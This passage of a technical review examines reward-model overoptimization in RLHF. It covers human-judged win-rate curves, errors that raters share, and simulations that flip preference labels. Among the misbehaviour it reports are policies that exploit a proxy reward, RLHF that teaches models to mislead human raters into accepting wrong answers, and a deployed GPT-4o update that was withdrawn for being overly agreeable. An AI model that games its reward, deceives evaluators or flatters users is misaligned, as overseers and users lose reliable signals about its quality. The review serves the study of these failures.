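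Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted the raters' preferences well across the best-of-n curve, which is plotted with a shaded band of one standard error. The researchers then used this model in place of people for their larger scaling experiments. They said it was a good predictor only when the policy had not been optimized with reinforcement learning.

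Reinforcement learning helped less. Raters preferred its answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and adding it to best-of-n brought little benefit. *WebGPT* lists overoptimization as one possible reason, because the reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation model and best-of-n, and may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. But the 58% comes from a single amount of training, which could be before or after the point where human preference peaked. The paper's other explanations, such as poorly tuned settings or best-of-n's advantage of having many attempts, don't require a peak.

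Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has well-known plots of reward against the square root of the KL divergence, but the scores came from reward models, not people. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model being optimized gave higher scores than the held-out one. This shows that the policy was exploiting something specific to one reward model. Any mistake that raters made in both halves would have raised both scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the two models could fail in the same way.

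The paper's human-judged curves show Elo scores for snapshots from different points in training. The scores come from crowdworkers, who talked with two snapshots at once and chose the better reply at each turn. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. Scores rose substantially during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

Anthropic's researchers found that much of that gap, which looks like overoptimization, came from a difference between the conversations used in training and those in the human test. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the human test, the snapshots wrote all of the assistant's replies. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations with the reward model, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' choices. A study that plots proxy reward on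 one set of prompts and human preference on another can therefore show a widening gap even if the policy hasn't exploited the reward model.

Crowdworkers also compared best-of-1, 4, 16 and 64 sampling, and they clearly preferred responses chosen from more samples. Neither this experiment nor the snapshots showed people coming to prefer a less optimized policy. Earlier in the project, however, the researchers had noticed that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. They concluded that these policies were overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. A single overall win rate could have hidden this, because gains in helpfulness can offset losses elsewhere. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

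### A fall judged by GPT-4o

Dai and colleagues report a more recent rise and fall under what they call human evaluation, but they used GPT-4o to imitate human judges. They tested a version of PPO that discourages the policy from choosing words that are very unlikely in the reward model's training data. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with a method that trains against the lowest score from several reward models. GPT-4o judged seven policies against one another: the starting model, and each method's policy after 79 and 158 training steps.

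| Policy | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, step 79 | 50.8% |
| Ordinary PPO, step 158 | 46.8% |
| Lowest of several rewards, step 79 | 53.2% |
| Lowest of several rewards, step 158 | 51.8% |
| New method, step 79 | 57.5% |
| New method, step 158 | 61.5% |

Dai and colleagues call the change in ordinary PPO a severe decline. Its win rate against the starting model fell by 4 points, and the later policy won 47.4% of direct comparisons with the earlier one. Most of the published win rates are multiples of 1/504, which suggests that each pair of policies received about 504 judgments. If so, each win rate has a standard error of at least 2.2 points. The direct comparison is then 1.2 standard errors from an even split, and the initial rise to 50.8% is even smaller.

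The later PPO policy also did worse than the earlier one against each of the other five policies, by 2.5 points on average, which is some further evidence of a real fall. These results aren't independent, because they all use the same responses from the two PPO policies. Confirming a difference as small as the one in the direct comparison would take about 2,900 verdicts, and more than twice as many from human raters who flip 16% of their labels. The study has much stronger evidence that the new method beats ordinary PPO, since the new method's final policy won 63% of their direct comparisons.

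### Differences between training runs

More judgments can't remove the uncertainty from training each policy only once. Ziegler and colleagues had three raters judge summaries of 1,024 Reddit posts for each pair of policies, and used the majority choice. The policy trained with 60,000 human labels beat the one trained with 15,000 on 79% of posts, but it beat the one trained with 30,000 on only 40%. Sampling error for 1,024 posts is about 1.6 points, far too small to explain the loss to the 30,000-label policy.

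Ziegler and colleagues thought noise had probably distorted the comparison. They left error bars out of a related set of human results because they had no estimate of the largest source of variation, randomness between training runs. Two runs with identical settings can produce policies of different quality, and a very precise human evaluation will pick up that difference.

Chance differences between training runs affect any curve that uses a separate PPO run for each penalty, such as the one from Stiennon and colleagues. If these differences move the win rate by a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points even with unlimited judgments. Detecting a 5-point fall would take about six runs at each penalty. Snapshots from a single run avoid part of this problem, but they show the peak for that run only. Best-of-n needs no policy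 training, so its curves vary only with the reward model and the sampled responses.

### Errors that raters share

All of these curves measure quality by raters' choices, so they can't show a decline that raters consistently miss. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. Good results in that case show that training has satisfied those people, but not that they were judging what the developers cared about.

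In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences," raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. A program that simply copied the first three sentences did even better, beating the references on 97% of posts and 89% of articles. Judged by these win rates alone, both systems would seem to summarize far better than people.

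Raters were rewarding a real strength of the copying policy, its accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked each model's summaries of 30 posts and 30 articles. The copying policy's summaries were accurate for 26 posts and 29 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate the reference summaries. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't told them to penalize copying. Raters who used copying as a quick check on accuracy could also overlook whether the summary covered the right things.

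Later work suggests that the preference for copied sentences on news articles was partly reasonable, because the reference summaries were often poor. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters more carefully, but those raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. In 20 of the 143 cases the researchers examined, a rater had scored the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference on a 7-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

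On Reddit posts, the two groups of raters reached opposite conclusions about simple copying. It did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' raters but beat the reference summaries almost every time with Ziegler and colleagues' raters. The two projects also selected posts differently and allowed different summary lengths, so the raters' training may not explain the whole reversal. But a result of 97% can look conclusive and still depend heavily on how a company instructed its raters.

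Stiennon and colleagues' optimized policies wrote longer summaries than the references, and adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points. The adjustment alone doesn't show whether raters valued the extra information or favored length for its own sake. Adjusting for length could also shift the point at which a curve peaks.

Optimization can make shared errors more common even if the raters don't change. Suppose half of a policy's answers to each question are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the same wrong answers fool every rater. Raters then approve 60% of all answers, and 75% of those are correct. If a reward model predicts approval perfectly, best-of-n with a large n will almost always pick an approved answer. The share of correct answers then rises from 50% to 75%, while approval rises from 60% to nearly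 100%.

At that point raters would judge almost all of the policy's answers correct, although a quarter are wrong. Raters caught 70% of the wrong answers before optimization but catch almost none afterwards, because best-of-n has filtered out the mistakes they can recognize. Correctness has improved in this example, so a rise in undetected errors doesn't by itself show that a policy has become worse.

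Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes which answers the policy produces. If convincing wrong answers are easier to learn than correct ones, the policy can move toward them without losing approval, so correctness falls while the human-judged curve stays flat at its maximum. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a version of this on question answering and programming, where training made people more likely to accept wrong answers but did not make the answers more correct.

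*WebGPT* describes conditions in which this could happen. Its raters judged whether an answer's references supported it, which is easier than checking the facts independently and improves agreement between raters. But they struggled to spot subtle fabrications, and the procedure rewarded the model for choosing references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly. The paper reports early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. It does not measure whether raters missed more errors as optimization increased.

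In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a deployed GPT-4o update that was overly agreeable. Testers had preferred the update in an A/B test, and a larger test would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing the problem. One likely reason is that a single agreeable reply can seem helpful, and a habit of agreeing becomes obvious only over many conversations. Expert testers had misgivings, but these were impressions rather than scores, and the measured results favored release. The case involves only two versions of the model, so it can't show where quality peaked.

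### What a missing peak means

A study that finds no fall in people's preference for a policy may have stopped too early or been too imprecise to detect one. Suppose quality follows the best-of-n law from the gold-model experiments and peaks at n = 16. By n = 64, the policy has lost only a tenth of its gain. If best-of-64 wins 68% of comparisons, as it did for *WebGPT*, best-of-16 would win about 70%. Detecting that 2-point difference would take roughly 8,400 judgments per policy, while the *WebGPT* researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons for the whole project.

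A study without a visible peak can still set a limit on how much quality has fallen. If two policies each receive 1,000 judgments and have equal win rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.4 percentage points in each direction. The researcher can then rule out a larger fall in quality, as judged by these raters, between the two policies. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to avoid a serious decline, but it doesn't help much in finding the peak.

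The result also applies only to the reward model the researchers used. Roughly every week, Anthropic's researchers collected new comparisons from their latest policies and retrained the reward model on them. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had been trained partly on these newer comparisons. Retraining probably moves the peak further out, because it gives the reward model examples of the high-scoring responses where it had been least reliable. A policy trained for just as long against the original reward model could still have passed its peak.

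A clear fall in judged quality is stronger evidence of overoptimization than the lack of a fall is evidence against it. Random rater errors make a fall look smaller than it is, and raters usually overrate an overoptimized policy when the reward model has learned their mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues observed a fall despite both effects. Where raters share such mistakes, their judgments probably peak later than true quality does. Estimating that delay would require scoring the same policies without relying on the raters' first impressions, for example by using answer keys or experts with enough time to check each claim.

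## Experiments that add label noise to simulated raters

With simulated raters, researchers can set the amount of label noise and compare policies trained with and without it. Since 2023, several teams have flipped a share of the labels used to train a reward model, optimized a policy against that model, and checked whether true reward peaked. They found that enough noise can make true reward rise and then fall where it would otherwise only rise. These results are weaker evidence that noise causes the falls seen with human raters, because peaks also occur with noiseless labels and because two of the teams used a flip rate that made the effect visible.

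### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so researchers could test training methods without paying for human labels. Each simulated rater is a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. But its choices were much more consistent than people's, so the team added variation.

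The simulated pool has 13 prompted raters: five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format, number of worked examples and how many comparisons they present at once. One GPT-4 rater is instructed to prefer long responses, and another to prefer short ones. For the training labels, half of the pool's choices are also replaced with coin flips. Half of those flips match the original choice by chance, so this reverses 25% of the labels.

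Dubois and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on demonstrations. They collected preferences between pairs of its responses to 10,000 instructions from three sources: people, the 13 simulated raters with label flips, and the single GPT-4 prompt. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains the policy to imitate best-of-n's choices. They measured win rates against Davinci003's responses.

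With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The noisy pool produced the same pattern, but the GPT-4 labels produced no fall. With GPT-4 labels, best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO, but human raters gave PPO the higher win rate (55.1% versus 50.7%). A researcher relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that these policies could safely be optimized much further.

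The three versions differ in their judges and KL penalties as well as their training labels. People judged the policies trained on human labels, the 13 raters without flips judged those trained on the noisy pool, and the GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on its own labels. The KL penalty in PPO was ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones, partly because the reward models' scores were on different scales.

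The human curve has limited precision too. Each human win rate came from 805 instructions and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so two policies would have to differ by about 7 points for an 80% chance of detection. One of the paper's tables gives a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16, and another gives 50.7% for best-of-1,024. If both are right, the human win rate barely fell between the two. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law predicts about 47% for best-of-1,024 if the peak was at n = 16. The two numbers may also be the same measurement, labeled differently in each table.

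### What produced the simulated fall

Dubois and colleagues compared the sources' consistency by measuring how often one label differed from the majority of three others. They call this rate the variance.

| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 raters, no flips | 0.26 |
| Human raters | 0.35 |
| 13 raters, 25% flips | 0.43 |

The researchers suggest that variability in human ratings partly explains the peak seen with human raters, because it makes the reward model worse. To test this in simulation, they ran best-of-n with and without label flips, using both the GPT-4 prompt and the pool of 13 simulated raters. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n in both cases, so disagreement among the 13 raters was not enough by itself to produce a fall. The flips produced most of the fall, which was strongest when they were combined with the 13 raters.

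In slides from a later talk, Dubois and colleagues state more firmly that noisy human feedback leads to overoptimization, while GPT-4's feedback leads to little or none. The simulation supports only part of this. The team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization. Because they tuned the noise to get this result, the similarity between the simulated and human curves doesn't count as a successful prediction.

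The variance figures allow a rough check on whether 25% is too high. If every pair is equally noisy, a variance of 0.26 means each label from the pool differs from the pool's usual choice about 20% of the time. Adding 25% flips raises that to 35%, which should give a variance of 0.43, the value the team measured. Matching the human variance of 0.35 would take only about 12% flips.

At a flip rate of 17.5%, the predicted variance is 0.39, so the simulated labels would already be noisier than human ones, yet the team saw no overoptimization. This comparison doesn't depend much on how noise varies between pairs. If the pool of raters is unanimous on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest, a flip rate of about 15% matches the noise in human labels, so labels flipped at 17.5% are still noisier.

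Random error at the human rate was apparently not enough to produce a visible fall in this simulator, so something else may have contributed to the fall seen with human raters. For example, people's preferences may be harder for a reward model to learn than language models' preferences, even if each person were perfectly consistent. Alternatively, the policies trained with 17.5% of labels flipped may have got slightly worse, but by too little to notice.

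AlpacaFarm also reports human evaluations of policies trained on different labels. The PPO policy trained on the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting policy's 44%. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. With 805 comparisons each, the 7-point difference is nearly three standard errors, so the noisier labels probably made the policy worse. The label flips may not explain the whole difference, because eight of the pool's 13 simulated raters ran on weaker models than GPT-4.

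### Flips in experiments with a gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added label noise to Gao and colleagues' design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model for human preferences as the gold model, and trained proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on its labels for 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels. They chose that rate because raters often disagree about 25% of the time, a figure for which they cite Stiennon and colleagues.

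Flipping 25% of simulated raters' labels to match 75% agreement between human raters treats a disagreement rate as a flip rate. Two simulated raters who each independently flip 25% of their labels agree only 62.5% of the time. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, 75% agreement corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%, and the 72% to 73% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues measured corresponds to about 16%.

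A flip rate of 25% is much closer to that of the human raters in AlpacaFarm, whose agreement with a majority vote implied a rate of about 26%. It also fits the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. So 25% is reasonable for some groups of raters, though not for the carefully trained ones that Coste and colleagues cite. AlpacaFarm's simulator is noisier than this because it adds 25% label noise to simulated raters who already disagree.

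Coste and colleagues tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one. They trained five proxy reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the five disagreed. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

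For proxies of 44 million parameters, none of the three combinations overoptimized under best-of-n with clean labels. When 25% of the labels were flipped, the average overoptimized, but the lowest score and the penalized average did not. The combinations also helped more when labels were noisy. Their final gold reward was higher than the average for single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels.

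These results suggest that flips give each reward model some large errors of its own. Averaging only reduces an error that one model makes, but taking the lowest score removes it unless the other four make it too. From the start of the PPO runs, the five models' scores also differed much more when the labels contained flips, even though all five had learned from the same flipped labels. None of the three combinations would correct an error that all five models shared.

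Some of the single 44-million-parameter models overoptimized even without flipped labels, while the one with the highest validation loss did not. These models differed only in their random seed, so chance differences in training can determine whether a peak appears within the range of n.

Coste and colleagues used noisy labels when they reproduced the earlier scaling results, because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see at the values of n they could run. This is a good reason to add noise when testing a remedy, since the test requires visible overoptimization. But it means that their curves, like AlpacaFarm's, don't estimate how much overoptimization ordinary human noise causes.

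In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 20,000 pairs, with and without the same 25% rate of flipped labels, and scored the policies with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold scores of policies trained against an ordinary reward model fell early in PPO. The team reduced this problem by continuing to train the reward model to generate text as well as score it.

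Dai and colleagues used a noise rate closer to most measurements of human raters. They reversed 15% of the labels used to train a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, which corresponds to 74.5% agreement between raters. Every training method then reached a lower gold reward than it had with clean labels, although with their own method gold reward still did not fall during training. Most of the other methods had already overoptimized with clean labels, so the experiment shows that 15% noise lowers gold reward, but not that it can cause gold reward to peak and then fall.

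### Changing the flip rate

Few studies optimize policies at more than two flip rates. AlpacaFarm compared four, and overoptimization generally increased with the rate. Coste and colleagues repeated their main experiment at a 35% flip rate, and conservative combinations of reward models still outperformed single reward models.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, reversed none, 20% or 40% of the labels in three existing preference datasets. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the resulting datasets and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark with curated labels.

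| Training data | Accuracy with no added flips | With 20% flips | With 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered reward model accuracy by 2 points with one dataset and 23 with another. The larger drop was with Skywork-Reward, which is carefully curated, so its reward model had more accuracy to lose. The total share of wrong labels also depends on how many were wrong before the flips. If a quarter of a dataset's labels are already wrong, reversing 20% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 35%, and reversing 40% raises it to 45%.

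In a separate simulation, Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained policies with PPO against a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The gold score declined late in training when 30% of the labels were flipped, but kept improving when the labels were clean. This comparison is more direct than AlpacaFarm's comparison of three label sources because the judge stayed the same. However, a 30% flip rate implies 58% agreement between raters, which is lower than nearly all measured rates.

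*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also varied the rate of flipped labels, and found that reward models' accuracy hardly changed over a range of rates, but the confidence of their predictions did. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the effect of label noise, which may appear only after optimization.

Reversing a fixed share of labels remains common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls it the standard protocol and says it simulates noisy, subjective or contradictory human labels. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead samples each label using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the gold scores.

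### Why noiseless labels still produce a peak

In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, every training label followed the gold score, yet the gold reward still rose and then fell. Overoptimization therefore does not require label noise. But the simplest model of a noisy reward, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error, predicts that the gold reward will not fall.

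Gao and colleagues proved that much the same holds when the error has another distribution but is small and bounded. They use this result to interpret the two coefficients in their law. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so independent error would make gold reward rise more slowly at first, which means a lower a. They attribute most of b, the coefficient that makes gold reward fall, to unfamiliar responses.

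Independent errors can also create a peak if they are rare and large. Suppose gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exactly right except that it adds 10 points to one response in 1,000, regardless of quality. Best-of-n then raises the gold score by about 1.5 at n = 10 and 2.3 at n = 100. The gain drops to about 1.4 at n = 1,000 and 0.9 at n = 3,000, because the selected response is increasingly likely to be one of the overrated ones, which are of average quality.

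In this example, the gain recovers to about 1.5 by n = 10,000 because the pool now contains about ten overrated responses and the proxy picks the best of them. Gao and colleagues' curves kept falling up to n = 60,000, which suggests their proxies' largest errors favored below-average responses.

Using clean labels, Dai and colleagues found direct evidence of such failures on unfamiliar responses. They sorted a policy's responses during PPO by whether they contained any word or word fragment that was very unlikely in the reward model's training data. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the policy's response contained no such word or fragment, and on 58% to 62% when it contained at least one. The unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on, so the policy was moving toward text on which the proxy was little better than chance.

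### How a flipped label becomes a lasting error

With unlimited data, uniform flips would barely affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the reward model's scores. If 25% of labels are flipped, the better response still wins 75% of the time, so a flexible reward model would learn the right order with smaller gaps between scores. This is why Dubois and colleagues describe their flips as unbiased and say that the pool represents the same underlying preferences with or without them.

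Real datasets are too small for the label flips to cancel out for every feature. A reward model learns from features that many responses share, such as length, tone or a particular phrase. Suppose an undesirable feature decides the outcome in only five training pairs. With a 25% flip rate, there is about a 10% chance that at least three of those five labels are wrong. At 15%, the chance is about 3%. For a feature that decides 100 pairs, a wrong majority is extremely unlikely at either rate.

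If most of the labels for a rare feature are wrong by chance and the reward model learns from them, it will consistently overrate responses with that feature. Scoring a response again doesn't remove the error. As with other rare flaws, accuracy hardly changes, but stronger optimization makes such responses more common.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a similar account, in which reward models memorize mistaken patterns from noisy labels and the policy then exploits them. Repeated training on the same pairs could make memorization worse, and Coste and colleagues went through their data five times.

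Clean labels can mislead a reward model in the same way. If the better response in four out of five pairs happens to contain a particular phrase, the model may learn to reward the phrase, though it has nothing to do with quality. Flipped labels and smaller datasets both make these chance correlations more common. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons produced higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and that models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

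Some of the harm from flips may therefore be the same as the harm from having fewer labels. As a rough guide, a flip rate of e leaves each label with (1 − 2e)² of its information, which is about half at 15% and a quarter at 25%. The same factor determines how many judgments a human evaluation needs. By this estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labels with 25% flips carried about as much information as 2,500 labels from the same pool with no flips added. Training one reward model on each set would show whether flips do any damage beyond this loss of information.

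### Model size and the range of optimization

The size of the reward model and how far the researchers optimize also affect whether an experiment with clean labels shows a peak. The table compares the three best-of-n experiments.

| Study | Proxy parameters | Training pairs | Largest n | Fall with no flips | Fall with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion | 90,000 | 60,000 | Yes | Uniform flips not used |
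| Coste and colleagues | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 46,000 | 12,500 | For some single models | Yes, at 25% |
| Dubois and colleagues | 7 billion | 10,000 | 1,024 | Not seen | Yes, from 25% |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell steadily as the reward model grew, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. AlpacaFarm had the largest proxy of the three and the shortest range, so its clean-label curves may have stopped before a fall became visible, even though its training set was smaller.

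The best-of-n law suggests that the experiment could easily have missed a peak in the clean-label curve. Best-of-1,024 in AlpacaFarm's simulator had a win rate about 8 points above the starting policy's. If a clean-label curve with a gain of that size peaked at n = 150, the win rate would fall by only 5% of the gain, or 0.4 points, by n = 1,024. For it to fall 3 points by then, the curve would have to peak at about n = 25 or earlier. So label flips may have moved an existing peak to a lower n, where the experiment could detect it, instead of creating one.

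The PPO results are also mixed. Dai and colleagues saw falls with clean labels and proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, while Zhang, Jing and colleagues saw none with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The two teams also used different data and training settings, so proxy size may not explain why their results differ.

### Noisy training labels, clean evaluation

All of these experiments add noise only to the labels that train the reward model, not to the judgments that score the policy. Coste and colleagues had their gold model score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, so random rater error does not affect the measured scores. Their simulation can show how flipped labels change the policy, but not how hard it would be for people to notice the change.

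AlpacaFarm's evaluation is less consistent because its 13 raters vary in their choices. But Dubois and colleagues left out the flips when scoring policies, reasoning that uniform noise doesn't change how models rank. That is true of expected win rates. Flipping 25% of labels turns a true win rate of 60% into 55% and leaves one of 50% unchanged, so the better policy still scores higher on average.

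With a limited number of judgments, the ranking of policies can easily change. Flipping 25% of the labels halves the measured difference between two policies. AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions are enough to detect a 7-point difference without flips, but with them the true difference would have to be 14 points.

In AlpacaFarm's simulation, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. If the simulated raters had been as noisy when scoring policies as when labeling the training data, a study of that size would have had about a 50% chance of detecting this 10-point rise, and would usually have missed a fall of a few points after the peak.

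## How closely artificial noise resembles human disagreement

Most simulations of overoptimization flip a fixed share of labels at random. Human raters err more on close comparisons, disagree with one another consistently and share some mistakes, so uniform flips leave out much of what makes human labels noisy. The form of the noise affects which errors more data would remove and which would remain for a policy to exploit.

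### What a reward model learns from each form of noise

If labels are flipped uniformly at a rate of e, each label favors the better response with probability 1 − e. From many labels on one pair, a reward model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss learns a score gap of log((1 − e)/e). At a flip rate of 25%, that gap is 1.1, whether the two responses are close in quality or far apart. Three responses can't all be 1.1 apart on one scale. If the labels cover all three pairs equally often, neighbors in the ranking end up 0.76 apart, and the best and worst end up 1.51 apart. The model ranks the responses correctly, but the gaps between their scores reflect rank instead of quality.

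Sampling labels from the Bradley-Terry model makes flips likelier when two responses score closely:

P(label favors A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/β))

A larger β means noisier labels. As data grow, the reward model recovers every true gap divided by β, so it learns both which response is better and by how much. Aouad and colleagues proved that this noise averages out in a simple setting, where they compare every response with every other and score each by its share of wins. As the number of responses grows, the expected loss from picking the top scorer instead of the truly best response shrinks to zero. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that the formula doesn't capture everything about how people choose.

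*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) adds a second step to the Bradley-Terry model. After the rater chooses, a distraction or deliberate tampering may reverse the choice, with a probability that depends on the content and on how the two responses relate. The resulting labels are harder to learn from because if response A wins 70% of them, the true gap between the responses could be small with no reversals, or very large with 30% of choices reversed.

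Raters can also have different reward functions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater i a separate utility u_i and averages the raters' choice probabilities:

P(label favors A) = average over i of 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i(A) − u_i(B))))

A single reward model can only fit the average of the raters' preferences. Suppose 60% of raters favor a detailed answer by a reward gap of 1, and 40% favor a concise one by a gap of 3. Most raters prefer the detailed answer, but only 46% of the labels favor it, so the reward model learns to score the concise answer higher. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't recover either group's reward.

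To simulate an error tied to a feature such as length, a researcher can add the feature f to the score that generates the labels:

P(label favors A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + c(f(A) − f(B)))))

If c is 0.5 per 100 words, the longer of two equally good responses that differ by 200 words is preferred in 73% of the labels. Even with unlimited data, the reward model learns r + c·f, so the error remains. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds a biased AI teacher similarly, by tilting the true reward along a random direction in a space of 20 features.

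Researchers in robot control have long combined several forms of artificial noise. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) simulated raters who compare short segments of a robot's behavior. Their program skips a comparison if neither segment earns enough reward and records a tie if the rewards are nearly equal. Otherwise it samples a Bradley-Terry choice, optionally giving later moments more weight, and then reverses the choice with a small probability. They tested one departure from a perfect rater at a time. Sampling or reversing choices often impaired learning, but ties and skips worked better than perfect labels on a four-legged walking task. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows the same design but applies all the departures at once.

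*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when people must choose between two responses, a single anonymous vote can't identify the process that produced it. An even split could come from people who all choose at random, from two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference but must answer anyway. A reward model trained on such votes learns the same thing in all three cases.

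### Equal agreement, different labels

For a close pair with a true gap of 0.4 and a clear pair with a true gap of 3.5, uniform flips at a rate of 16% and Bradley-Terry sampling with β = 1 both give an average agreement rate of 73%, but they produce very different labels.

| Noise | Pair | Wrong labels per 100 | Agreement rate | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | Close | 16 | 73% | 1.7 |
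| Uniform flips | Clear | 16 | 73% | 1.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | Close | 40 | 52% | 0.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | Clear | 3 | 94% | 3.5 |

Bradley-Terry sampling produces more wrong labels overall, but uniform flips produce five times as many on the clear pair. This difference grows when a reward model must learn about a rare flaw from a few labels. With five labels on a serious flaw, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time under uniform flips and 0.02% of the time under Bradley-Terry sampling. For a slight flaw, with a gap of 0.4, the majority is wrong 3% of the time under uniform flips and 32% under Bradley-Terry sampling. Uniform flips therefore leave more large errors in the reward model, which strong optimization tends to find. At the same agreement rate, uniform flips probably exaggerate the fall in true quality compared with noise that mostly affects close pairs.

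Real raters fall somewhere between the two. They sometimes mislabel clear pairs, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* their slight preferences were so unstable over three days that the researchers tested models only on strong preferences.

Assuming the wrong form can also spoil a correction for noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loss from Provably Robust DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of labels flipped at a known rate e:

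corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss on the label − e × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2e)

This removes the bias that uniform flips cause. Suppose a developer sees 73% agreement, sets e to 0.16 and applies the correction to the Bradley-Terry labels above. The learned gap for the close pair rises from 0.4 to 0.6. For the clear pair, the correction assumes more flips than there are, so training pushes the two scores apart without limit.

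Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how much the form of the noise matters. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies. They added noise at rates from 5% to 50%, using uniform flips, Bradley-Terry sampling or normally distributed errors in each response's score. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model on the labels with DPO and used the gold model to compare its responses with the starting model's.

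At equal flip rates, all three forms of noise did similar harm. Below a 30% flip rate, raising the rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Two of the forms are almost the same, because the sampled responses were grouped into separate pairs and comparing scores with normally distributed errors gives nearly the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula. The test therefore mainly compares uniform flips with flips concentrated in close pairs.

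The study by Gao, Alon and Metzler also can't show whether the form of noise changes when overoptimization begins, because its policies were probably not overoptimized. A stronger KL penalty should help an overoptimized policy, but it generally didn't help these.

The form of noise did matter when the researchers removed pairs on which the gold model was unsure. Keeping only pairs with at least 80% confidence discarded more than half the data, but it raised win rates under the two forms that depend on scores. It didn't help with uniform flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. Whether a remedy works in simulation can therefore depend on the noise a researcher chose. The filter also used the gold model's confidence, which has no direct equivalent for human raters, and filtering by raters' confidence didn't help Stiennon and colleagues.

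### Random errors and shared errors

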